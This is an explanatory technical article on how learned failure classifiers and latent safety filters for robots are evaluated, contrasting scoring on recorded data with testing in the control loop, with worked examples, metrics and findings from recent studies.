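# Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation of learned safety classifiers and filters in robot control

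## What do failure classifiers and safety filters do, and what are the two kinds of test?

A learned safety filter is software that checks a robot's actions while the robot moves and replaces those it rates as dangerous. A learned failure classifier takes the robot's sensor readings at one moment and outputs whether something has already gone wrong, such as a collision or a spill. Filters that work from camera images usually contain such a classifier, but a good score for the classifier does not by itself show that the filter works well, because researchers test the two differently. They score the classifier on recorded data. They test the filter by letting it control a real or simulated robot and counting what goes wrong.

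Older filters need equations for how the robot moves and a formula for what counts as failure. Both are easy to write for a car avoiding a pillar. Nobody has a good formula for sweets spilling out of an open bag, although anyone can recognise the spill in a photograph. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead learned both the motion and the failure condition from recorded images and actions. Many later studies build on their design, the latent safety filter.

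### The parts of a filter

The input is an observation, which consists of one or more camera images, usually with readings from the robot's joints or wheels. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses the observation into a latent state, a vector that should keep the information that matters and drop the rest. In Nakamura and colleagues' driving test, the observation is a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels plus the car's heading, and the latent state has 544 numbers. The filter cannot use any information the encoder drops. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that two situations with the same latent state get the same decision about the same action, even if the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other.

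The encoder is half of a world model. The other half predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Training it requires recordings of the robot acting, which for the car were 2,000 short drives with random steering. A filter can use the world model to predict what an action would lead to without the robot performing it. Researchers call this imagination, and it works by feeding the model's predictions back into it as input.

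The failure classifier is a small network that takes the latent state as input. Its raw output, the margin function l, is a real number that is negative in the failure set (the states that count as failures) and positive outside it. People label recorded observations as failed or not, and training pushes l below a small negative number for the failures and above a small positive one for the rest. People also choose what counts as a failure. In the block-lifting task of Nakamura and colleagues, the robot may touch, push and tilt two red blocks, and only a fallen block is a failure. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that lets the user pick, at run time, an image of what to avoid. The failure set is then everything close enough to that image in the latent space.

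So far nothing in the system looks ahead. That is the task of the safety value function V, which satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, a is an action, and f is the dynamics function, so f(s, a) is the state one step later. The maximum is over every action the robot can take. The equation sets the value of a state to the smaller of its current margin and the best value the robot can reach with its next action. The next state's value is defined the same way, so V(s) accounts for all later steps. It is the lowest margin the robot will meet from s if it acts as safely as possible.

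If V(s) is negative, the robot cannot avoid failure. These states form the unsafe set, which control theorists also call the backward reachable set. V cannot exceed l, because l is one of the two numbers in the minimum. The unsafe set therefore contains the entire failure set, plus every state in which the robot has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing.

Engineers can solve the equation on a grid of states when there are few variables. The cost grows exponentially with their number, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, put the limit at about six. A latent state of 544 numbers is far out of reach. Latent filters therefore put the latent state z in place of s and the world model in place of f, and learn V by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) connected the two fields in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi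 Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. The trials take place inside the world model. For the car, Nakamura and colleagues start each one from a recorded observation and stop after 25 predicted steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data. The learned function, often called the critic, solves a slightly different equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

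Here z′ is the predicted next latent state, and γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. Discounting also gives distant danger less weight, so a state from which failure is certain but far off can still get a value above zero.

The same training produces the fallback policy, which picks the action that leads to the highest value one step later. The car has only three actions (hard left, straight, hard right), so the filter can compare them all. A robot arm has a continuous range of motions, so it needs a second network to output the best one.

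What remains is the switching rule. The nominal policy, meaning the task controller or a human operator, proposes an action. The filter predicts the next state and applies one test:

- if V(next state) > ε, run the nominal action;
- otherwise, run the fallback policy's action.

Control theorists call this rule least-restrictive because, with a perfect V, it overrides only the actions that would carry the robot into the unsafe set. The threshold ε can be zero in theory, but engineers set it higher to absorb numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for a simulated arm and 0.3 for a real one, while Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, used 0.15 and 0.2. These values depend on the scale of each learned margin function, so a filter with a higher threshold is not necessarily more cautious. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters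 using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, describe a "critic-only" version of the rule that needs no prediction at run time, because the critic outputs a value directly from the current latent state and the proposed action.

### A car that can no longer turn away

Hsu and colleagues give the standard warning that a system that has not failed is not necessarily safe. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it is unsafe even before it hits anything. The difference can be calculated for Nakamura and colleagues' car, which moves at a constant 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, and must stay out of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The car's tightest turning circle has a radius of 0.8 m, which is its speed divided by its maximum turning rate.

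Suppose the car heads straight for the obstacle's centre from a distance d. The best way to avoid it is to turn as sharply as possible, say to the left. The car then follows a circle whose centre is 0.8 m to its left. By Pythagoras, the circle's centre is √(d² + 0.8²) from the obstacle's centre. The car gets past only if this distance is at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m, so d must be at least √1.05, or about 1.02 m. If the car is any closer, it will hit the obstacle whichever way it steers.

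With the distance to the obstacle's edge as the margin, both functions have simple formulas on this line of approach.

| Distance d to the centre (m) | Margin l = d − 0.5 | Value V = √(d² + 0.8²) − 1.3 | In the failure set? | In the unsafe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 | no | no |
| 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.00 | no | on the boundary |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.17 | no | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.30 | no | yes |
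| 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.36 | yes | yes |

If the car drives straight on, about half a second, or ten control steps of 0.05 s, passes between the point of no return and contact. A perfect failure classifier correctly outputs "safe" at every one of these steps because the car has not hit anything yet, but this output does not help the car avoid the collision. A perfect filter acts just before the ten steps begin. At 1.05 m, one more step straight ahead would bring the car to 1.00 m, where V is about −0.02, so the filter turns the car instead. Raising the threshold from zero to 0.1 m would move the override about 12 cm further out, or two to three steps earlier.

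This calculation uses the published parameters and ignores the edges of the arena, which lie 1 m from the obstacle's centre on each side. The two sets also differ in tasks where no formula exists. In the block-lifting task, the learned value function flagged a recorded failure at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged it only at step 28, when they had fallen.

### Choosing the threshold from data

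Learned scores contain errors, and conformal calibration chooses a threshold that limits one kind, the miss or false safe, in which the system accepts an unsafe case as safe. Mootz and colleagues describe the method for a filter that refuses actions with high risk scores. The designer collects n unsafe actions that were not used in training, computes their scores, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down and δ is the tolerated miss probability. With 99 unsafe actions and δ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and a new unsafe action will fall below it at most 5% of the time. The method needs little data, but the number of examples limits how low a miss rate it can enforce. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the minimum as 1/(n + 1), which is just under 4% for 25 examples. The guarantee holds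 however bad the scores are, but it does not limit false alarms, which are safe cases treated as unsafe. These must be counted separately because an alarm that always sounds would also satisfy the guarantee, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues observe in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, and the misses may come in clusters. Most importantly, the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that no ordering of them all is more likely than another. A working filter can itself break this condition, since its recovery actions may lead to kinds of trajectories that the calibration set lacks, as Cao and Bansal note.

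### Current failure, later failure and risky actions

"Failure detection" covers several kinds of prediction. A failure classifier detects whether the robot is failing now, while other monitors predict whether the task will fail later. SAFE, which Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite in *WAtcher*, predicts later failure from the internal features of a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that turns images and a written instruction into movements). A failed task is not necessarily dangerous. For example, an arm that closes its gripper beside a cup fails to grasp it but does no harm. Shan and colleagues therefore do not count task failure alone as a hazard when they label their data.

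Monitors can also predict danger, but their predictions may not measure the same thing as V. The driver-warning system of Luo and colleagues should raise an alert when an unsafe situation is coming "in the absence of corrective action", whereas V assumes the best possible correction. If the car above has an inattentive driver and is 1.2 m from the obstacle's centre, heading straight for it, the system should raise an alert even though V is still positive, because a hard turn would avoid the collision.

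A filter has to rate the proposed action, not only the situation. Safe-Guard, the safety component in *WAtcher*, takes the current camera views, the robot's state, a short sequence of proposed commands and a predicted image of their outcome. It uses these to compute a risk between 0 and 1, and the robot retreats if the risk is above a threshold. A model can be good at recognising danger but bad at rating actions. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) trained one critic that never received the proposed action, and it detected dangerous states as well as the critics that did. However, it gives every action in a given state the same score, so it cannot help a robot choose between them.

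Most of these components could be used only to trigger an alarm. A filter also needs a way to intervene and a safe alternative action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter checks and corrects commands even when no alarm has gone off.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In open-loop evaluation, researchers score a component on data that its own outputs do not influence. In closed-loop evaluation, they run it in the control loop, where its outputs affect the states that follow. Tabbara and colleagues do both in one study. They score failure classifiers on labelled observations, measuring accuracy and, where the simulator supplies the true distance to the obstacle, how closely the output tracks it. They run each filter for 50 simulated episodes and count the failure states the robot enters and how often it reaches its goal.

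The choice of test determines which states the component is tested on. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving research, describes open-loop evaluation as scoring a policy on the expert's states and closed-loop evaluation as scoring it on the states the policy itself produces. The same distinction applies to filters. Suppose every recording of the car shows it driving straight into the obstacle or straight past it. The first time a filter swerves at 1.05 m, it puts the car in a tight turn around the obstacle, a state unlike any in the recordings.

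Researchers can also close the loop for some parts of a scene and leave it open for others. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, the tested car receives simulated images that change as it moves, while all other vehicles repeat their recorded paths without reacting to it.

Authors in this field use "open-loop" for at least three procedures. The term "open-loop evaluation" is clearest when it refers to only one of them, the scoring of recorded observations.

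Another is an imagined rollout, in which the world model encodes one observation and then predicts each later step from its own predictions, with no new observations to correct it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) includes such a test, in which the model simulates 16 proposed actions and the researchers record the highest failure probability it predicts along the way. No filter intervenes, so the result reflects how well the model predicts what will happen and how well the classifier identifies failures in those predictions.

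Finally, some tests use replay, in which a robot repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded demonstration that spills the sweets, with the filter switched on and with bags that were not in the filter's training data. Cao and Bansal ran 480 trials with replayed throws of a tomato on a real arm and call them "open-loop replays". The nominal actions are open-loop because they follow the recording whatever happens. But once the filter overrides an action, the arm departs from the recorded path, and every later decision of the filter depends on the earlier ones. A replay with an active filter is therefore a closed-loop test of the filter, with a nominal policy that cannot respond to the filter's overrides.

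## Why are failure classifiers scored on recorded observations?

The correct output of a failure classifier depends only on the robot's current state. A bottle lying on its side has fallen, regardless of which controller knocked it over or what the robot does next. The classifier also does not act, so an error on one frame does not affect later frames. Researchers can therefore record and label a set of frames once and score any number of classifiers on it.

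Recorded observations let researchers compare classifiers fairly and with little effort. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) showed the same 500 frames to eleven vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, so differences in their scores cannot come from some models having easier episodes. Slow models can also be scored. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) included in its simulated comparison a method that needs 1.45 seconds per step, but left it out on real arms because of the delay. Using recordings also limits damage to robots. The 500 frames come from 5,000 simulated episodes, 88.6% of which contain a safety violation, and repeating thousands of collisions on a real arm for each new classifier would be impractical.

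The argument has one weak point even for a pure classifier, because the label depends on the state but the classifier receives only an observation. In some of the 2026 images, the arm overlaps an obstacle, and it is hard to tell without depth information whether the two touch. The simulator's label is correct, but a classifier may be unable to infer it from that view, so a low score can be due to the camera as much as the model.

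The argument fails when an alarm stops the robot or calls the fallback policy, because each decision then changes the later observations. The same problem arises when engineers use the classifier to train a controller. In one task from a 2025 study by Tabbara and colleagues, a humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, and the simulator supplied only yes-or-no contact labels. The researchers trained a classifier on those labels and used its output as the margin function for learning the safety critic. Reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high values, including mistaken ones. The fallback policy may therefore move into states that the classifier misjudges and the recordings barely cover.

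### From recordings to a scored classifier

The recordings must contain failures, but a competent controller produces few. For a simulated car-following task, Tabbara and colleagues added noise to the controller to cause collisions. For the 2026 dataset, they had π0.5, a vision-language-action model, do tabletop tasks after placing a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book close to its likely path. They did not instruct the policy to avoid these objects, and no filter intervened.

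The labels came from the simulator's logs. A frame counts as a failure if the arm, an object it holds or an object it pushes is touching a forbidden obstacle, or if such an obstacle has toppled. This rule omits displaced obstacles, which the instructions to the vision-language models also counted as failures. If the arm nudges a bottle sideways and withdraws, the bottle is upright and nothing is touching it, so the frame is labeled "safe" although the instructions count it as a failure. A single image may not show that the bottle has moved.

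Tabbara and colleagues trained their 2025 classifiers with a hinge loss. With the margin function l negative for failures, the loss on one frame is:

- max(0, α + l) if the frame shows a failure;
- max(0, α − l) if it does not.

With α = 1, a failure frame has no loss at l = −1.5, a loss of 0.7 at l = −0.3, and a loss of 1.4 at l = 0.4, which is on the wrong side of zero. The margin α prevents the network from reaching zero loss by outputting zero for every frame, which it could do if α were zero. Once a frame lies beyond the margin, the loss no longer changes with l, so l need not keep growing as the robot moves away from danger. The training objective therefore includes a gradient penalty, which discourages slopes steeper or flatter than a chosen value between failure and non-failure examples.

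The next step is to split the data into training and test sets by episode. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a classifier trained on some frames of an episode can do well on the others just by recognising the episode. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) state that each episode must lie wholly in one set. This may not be enough. Their training and test episodes were separate runs but began from the same stored simulator states with the same random seed, so they do not present their scores as predictions for independent episodes. Holding out whole tasks is stricter. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure monitor trained on seven of ten simulated household tasks and tested on the other three.

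A failure classifier has a natural threshold at l = 0. Monitors that output an anomaly score have none, so their designers usually set one from successful episodes. This is conformal calibration on successes instead of failures, which limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about misses. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful episodes to calibrate each task and allows a false-alarm rate of 5%. The threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 episodes, because a twentieth successful episode drawn in the same way has at most a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding them all.

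These choices must not use the test episodes. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the published code of FIPER, another failure monitor, selects its settings based on their results on the test episodes. When they chose the settings on half of the episodes and scored on the other half, an accuracy measure that gives less credit to late alarms fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on one task.

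### What the scores measure

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of failure frames and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. The table gives its scores on two sets of 10,000 frames.

| | Half the frames are failures | 1% of the frames are failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 90% | 8% |
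| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand one only 90 of 1,080 alarms are real. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same in both columns despite this difference. Accuracy also has a worse defect, because a classifier that never raises an alarm would score 99% on the right-hand set, while its balanced accuracy would be 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real and the share of failures detected. It falls when failures are rare, so F1 scores from datasets with different shares of failures are not comparable. For half the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.9%.

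The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure frame gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like balanced accuracy, it does not depend on how common failures are. Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut a vision-language-action model's success from 57 to 17 episodes in 100. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to identify the last steps before each failure. The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.972, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the fraction of alarms that are real across all thresholds, was only 0.352.

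With a threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images, the same classifier raised 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, since the policy often fails on unaltered images too. The warnings covered only 2.63% of the steps, which would look harmless as a per-frame rate, but an operator would be interrupted about three times per task.

None of these scores depends on how far a safe state is from failure. To test whether the classifier's output tracks that distance, Tabbara and colleagues computed the correlation between the output and the true distance to the obstacle. A high correlation means that the output falls steadily as the robot approaches, but the output may still reach zero at the wrong distance. If the output were always the true distance plus 20 cm, the correlation would be perfect and the classifier would miss shallow collisions.

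Calibration means different things for a risk score and a threshold. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, one in five frames with a score of 0.2 is a failure. The score depends on how common failures were in the calibration data, so if half of those frames were failures, it will be far too high where failures are rare. A threshold is calibrated if it produces the error rate its designer chose, and thresholds often miss that rate on new data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, built a monitor modelled on SAFE and set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful episodes, but the rate on held-out episodes was 26.5%.

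The time from alarm to failure matters most for intervening, but it is the hardest quantity to define because someone must decide when the failure began. The surgical-robot study counts a detection only if the score is above the threshold at or after a marked onset, and lists earlier alarms separately. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one monitor was faster than another on two groups of simulated tasks, but 29 to 38% of its alarms came before the failure onset, compared with 7 to 21% for the slower one. Timing alone cannot show whether an early alarm was a real warning or a false alarm in an episode that happened to fail later.

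### Vision-language models as failure detectors

A general model that could recognise any failure described in words would remove the need to train a classifier for each kind of failure. Tabbara and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 by giving eleven models a constraint, such as "avoid the wine bottle", and views from an external camera and a wrist camera.

On 250 failure frames and 250 safe ones, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models, at 0.758. It accepted 95.2% of the safe frames but caught only 56.4% of the failures. GPT-5.5 was second, with an accuracy of 0.720, and caught 52.8% of the failures. Five of the models labeled nearly every frame safe, which gives an accuracy close to 0.5 on a balanced set but would give an accuracy close to 1 on ordinary robot data, where nearly all frames are safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the failures but accepted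 only 35.6% of the safe frames.

The researchers also showed the models 500 pairs of images and asked which image was safer. Half the pairs contained one failure and one safe frame. The rest contained either two safe frames, where the correct choice was the one with more room between the gripper and the obstacle, or two failures, where the correct choice was the one in which the arm had touched the obstacle without toppling it. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.652, while guessing would score 0.5. Even perfect answers would not define a failure set, because the safer of two images may still show a failure.

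The best accuracy on 276 windows of ten frames was 0.547, again from Gemini, even though short sequences should help with failures that are ambiguous in one image. Three models that called every window safe scored 0.315, so about 87 windows were safe and 189 contained a failure. A program that always answered "failure" would have scored 0.685, higher than all eleven models. Gemini's balanced accuracy on the windows works out to 0.65, well below its 0.76 on single frames.

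Part of the difficulty is basic perception. Gemini was right 74% of the time when asked which object the gripper was holding, and no other model exceeded 52%. The researchers concluded that the models might help label training data but were not reliable enough to define a filter's failure set, and they trained their own filter on the simulator's true distances. Later models may do better than the versions tested.

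### Monitors for learned policies

A runtime failure monitor tracks a policy during an episode and raises an alarm if it predicts that the task will fail. Most researchers score these monitors on recordings, although the case for open-loop scoring is weaker here. Whether an episode will fail depends on what the robot does next, and the recorded outcome comes from an episode in which nobody responded to the alarm.

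SAFE's developers trained their monitor with a single success-or-failure label for each episode. Its area under the ROC curve on unseen tasks, averaged over four simulated benchmarks, was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Xu and colleagues trained their monitors without any failures. These monitors score how unusual the current observation or action is, and the best ones reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms. When the researchers changed the scene on the real arms, such as by crumpling the towel to be folded, monitors with thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful episode.

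*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure monitor for a two-armed robot that a technician operated remotely in a data centre. The monitor used a world model's uncertainty as its alarm signal, and it classified 95.1% of failures and 87.9% of normal recordings correctly. But the test set had only nine failures and seven normal recordings, so each failure counts for 11 percentage points. The figure for normal recordings had a standard deviation of 17 points, depending on which ones the researchers used for calibration.

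High scores on whole episodes can also come from episode length alone. In most benchmarks, a successful episode ends when the task is done, while a failed one continues until time runs out. Li and colleagues replaced the monitor with a clock that counts steps and uses no sensors. On PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. The highest balanced accuracy a clock can reach is ½(1 + D), where D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successful episodes that have ended and the share of failed ones that have. If every successful episode ends before the first failed one, D is 1 and the clock can classify every episode correctly. This limit was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of episodes.

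To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with a fixed policy and changed only the stopping rule. The clock scored 0.500 when episodes had equal length and 0.965 when they stopped at success. Some monitors have a built-in tendency to behave like clocks. One version of SAFE adds a positive amount to its score at every step. The training targets in *ReAP* (2026) rise in a straight line from 0 at the start of a failed episode to 1 at its end, regardless of what the camera shows.

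The remedy is to compare episodes that are still running at the same step, where a clock, meaning a detector that uses only elapsed time, can only score 0.5. A quarter of the way through PushT, FIPER's balanced accuracy on such episodes was 0.533. Penalising late alarms also helps. With that penalty, the clock did not do significantly better than FIPER on any of five tasks.

The monitors also differ in how their developers report timing, and the alarms rarely had any effect on the robot.

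| Work | Episodes scored | Timing reported | Did alarms affect the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | simulated, plus 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 real tasks | average time of first alarm | no |
| Xu and colleagues | simulated and real | average time of first alarm | no |
| Ward and colleagues | 16 real | none | no |
| *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* | 320 failures, 80 successes | alarms before and after onset, computing delay | no |
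| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | simulated, plus 11 failures and 8 successes on a real stove task | alarm time relative to failure onset | no |
| Mahato and Ren | 100 simulated per condition | time from warning to logged failure | only in exploratory runs, where a warning replaced the policy's action with a dummy action |

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues estimated what acting on the alarms would achieve. They saved the simulator's state every eight or ten steps, restored it, and ran 128,340 continuations in which the policy either carried on or first performed a scripted recovery. Of 66 failed episodes by one policy, only 14 contained a saved state from which carrying on was likely enough to succeed. Adding the recovery script as an option raised that number to 34. In the other 32 episodes, neither response would have helped, however early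 the alarm came.

They also used ordinary logs to calculate whether stopping the robot and starting again is worthwhile. One simple monitor raises an alarm when the gripper stops making progress. It caught 88% of that policy's failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saves 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets under the study's assumption that a typical successful episode counts as a tenth of a reset. A false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot abandons a good attempt and has to make another. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about fourteen detected failures. With 14% of episodes failing, the monitor breaks even only if it interrupts no more than 1.01% of the successful ones, but it interrupted 7.25%.

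The usual detection and timing scores favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons on the study's main test sets, but no monitor had a lower cost than never interrupting the robot in any of the 15 corresponding cost comparisons. This result depends on the assumed costs and on how often the policy fails. When the researchers weakened the policy until it failed in 34% of episodes, the SAFE-style monitor saved up to 0.04 resets per completed task, because there were more failures to catch and fewer good attempts to interrupt.

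## Why must a safety filter be tested while it controls the robot?

When a safety filter overrides an action or fails to override an unsafe one, it affects which states the robot reaches next. Recorded data is unlikely to contain many of those states unless a similar filter was running when researchers collected the data.

### Two averages over different states

Let e(s, a) be 1 if the filter misjudges the proposed action a in state s, and 0 if it is right. Both kinds of test estimate an average of e, but over different cases:

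- open-loop error = E[e(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from D, the recorded states and actions;
- closed-loop error = E[e(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from P, the states and proposals that arise when the nominal policy, the filter and the fallback policy run together.

Changing the filter's threshold changes e in both lines. It also changes P in the second line, because the robot travels through different states, but D stays the same.

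If no case is more than C times as common in P as in D, the closed-loop error is at most C times the open-loop error. The ratio P/D is infinite if the robot can reach states that the recordings lack, and then a small open-loop error does not limit the closed-loop error. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a ratio of this kind to analyse policies that copy an expert.

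Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded decisions lie near the boundary of the unsafe set, and the filter gets 50 of those wrong and all the others right. Its open-loop error is 0.5%. If the robot spends 40% of its time near the boundary once the filter is running, and the filter is still wrong half the time there, the closed-loop error is 20%. If the recordings had contained no boundary states, the open-loop error would have been zero. The closed-loop error can also be lower than the open-loop error, and would be zero if the nominal policy never approached the boundary.

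Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured such a shift. Their filter uses a control barrier function, which is positive or zero in safe states. It replaces each proposed action with the closest one that, according to a learned model, keeps the function from falling too fast. The researchers added a margin large enough to cover 95% of the model's errors in recordings from one policy. On new episodes of that policy, the margin covered 94 to 96% of errors. On policies later trained by reinforcement learning, median coverage was 31% for one drone task, and the lowest coverage on any drone task was 3%.

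The recordings were the cause, because the policy that produced them took nearly the same action every time it was in a given state, so the model could not separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. For one drone, the model had the sign of one motor's effect wrong, yet it predicted well as long as the drone flew as it had in the recordings. Collecting data with much more random variation in the actions raised median coverage on the drone tasks to between 88% and 96%. Keeping the poor model and widening the margin also restored coverage, but the margins grew 5- to 13-fold and left the filter little room to correct the drone's altitude. Because the margin itself affects which states the robot visits, Kushwaha and Biron finally tested each candidate margin on new closed-loop episodes.

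### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning studied this problem earlier. They train a policy to copy an expert's actions, using states that the expert visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound because the copy's actions influence its own later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

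J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π* is the expert, π is the copy, J is the expected total cost over T steps (at most 1 per step), and ε is the copy's error rate on the expert's states. In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the squared term with a simple calculation. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a copy that never recovers is wrong for all T − t + 1 steps from step t on. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the copy is wrong for 4.9 steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only one step. With T = 200, the average rises to 18.8.

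This is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states the copy itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. This bound grows only in proportion to T when u is constant, and u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps. Spencer and colleagues found that plain copying did very well on the usual benchmarks, which they consider too easy to reveal the problem. Continuous actions, such as a robot arm's motions, can make the compounding worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says that compounding appears milder when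 states and actions are discrete.

These theorems are about copying an expert, so their growth rates do not apply to filters, but it still matters whether the robot can recover from an error. After a false alarm, the robot can often resume its task. It cannot recover if the filter misses an action that takes it into the unsafe set, because that set is defined as the states from which no action can prevent failure.

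Feedback can also reach a policy or filter directly through its inputs. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has learned to brake whenever it has just braked, so braking once by mistake keeps it braking. In the hardware tests of Nakamura and colleagues, the world model predicts from the last three observations and actions. After an override, these include actions by the fallback policy.

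### Time spent near the boundary

A least-restrictive filter does nothing until the robot is about to enter the unsafe set, which suggests that many of its decisions fall near the set's boundary, though this depends on the nominal policy. Suppose the nominal policy keeps steering a car towards an obstacle. The filter turns the car away, the value rises above the threshold, and the nominal policy regains control and steers back towards the obstacle. The car then moves along the boundary, where a small error in the value function is enough to reverse the filter's decision. If the nominal policy stays well clear of the obstacle, the car never reaches the boundary.

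Kushwaha and Biron counted the steps on which the robot was close enough to a limit for their filter's margin to matter. These were at most 3% of steps on the drone tasks, but 69% and 99% on two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, presumably because the policies earned more reward by running close to the limit. Their filter adjusts actions gradually instead of switching to a fallback policy, so the percentages may differ for a least-restrictive filter.

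A filter can also fail by switching too late near the boundary of the safe set. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a car with an exact model of its motion, perfect knowledge of its state, and a value function computed on a fine grid. The nominal controller ignored obstacles. The filter switched to the fallback policy when the value reached zero, but it could act only at intervals of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Because the car could cross the boundary between updates, 5 to 11 of 100 runs stayed safe, depending on the interval. When the filter instead switched as soon as the car might reach the boundary before the next update, 67 to 86 runs stayed safe.

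Scoring the value function on a set of states would not have exposed this fault, since the function was about as accurate as the grid allowed. Nakamura and colleagues' switching rule avoids part of the delay by checking the predicted next state instead of the current one. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) similarly warns that a filter meant to make sure a robot reaches a target can fail with the slightest delay if it switches at the last moment.

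### How small miss rates add up

A filter with a low error rate per decision can still have a high failure rate per episode, because an episode can contain many dangerous proposals. Suppose a filter misses 2% of the proposals that would take the robot into the unsafe set, and the nominal policy makes 20 of them in an episode. If the misses are independent, the filter catches all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. That leaves a 33% chance of at least one miss, and one is enough to cause a failure. To reduce that chance to 5%, the filter would have to miss no more than about 0.26% of such proposals.

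Misses are often not independent, so the true risk can be lower or higher than an estimate that assumes independence. It is lower if misses cluster. Suppose glare hides the obstacle in 2% of episodes, and the filter misses every dangerous proposal in those episodes and none in the others. The average miss rate is still 2%, but only 2% of episodes contain a miss. Repeated proposals can also make misses cluster. If the robot is stuck and the nominal policy proposes the same action from the same state 20 times, a filter whose output depends only on the state and action either catches all 20 or misses all 20.

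The risk is higher if misses are spread across episodes. With a 2% miss rate at each of the 20 proposals, the chance of at least one miss reaches 40% if no episode contains more than one. It can rise further if overrides lead to states where the filter is less accurate. For example, if the filter misses 2% of dangerous proposals before its first override and 10% afterwards, the chance of at least one miss in 20 is 87%. A test on recordings of the nominal policy without a filter would measure a miss rate of 2%, because the recordings contain no states that follow an override.

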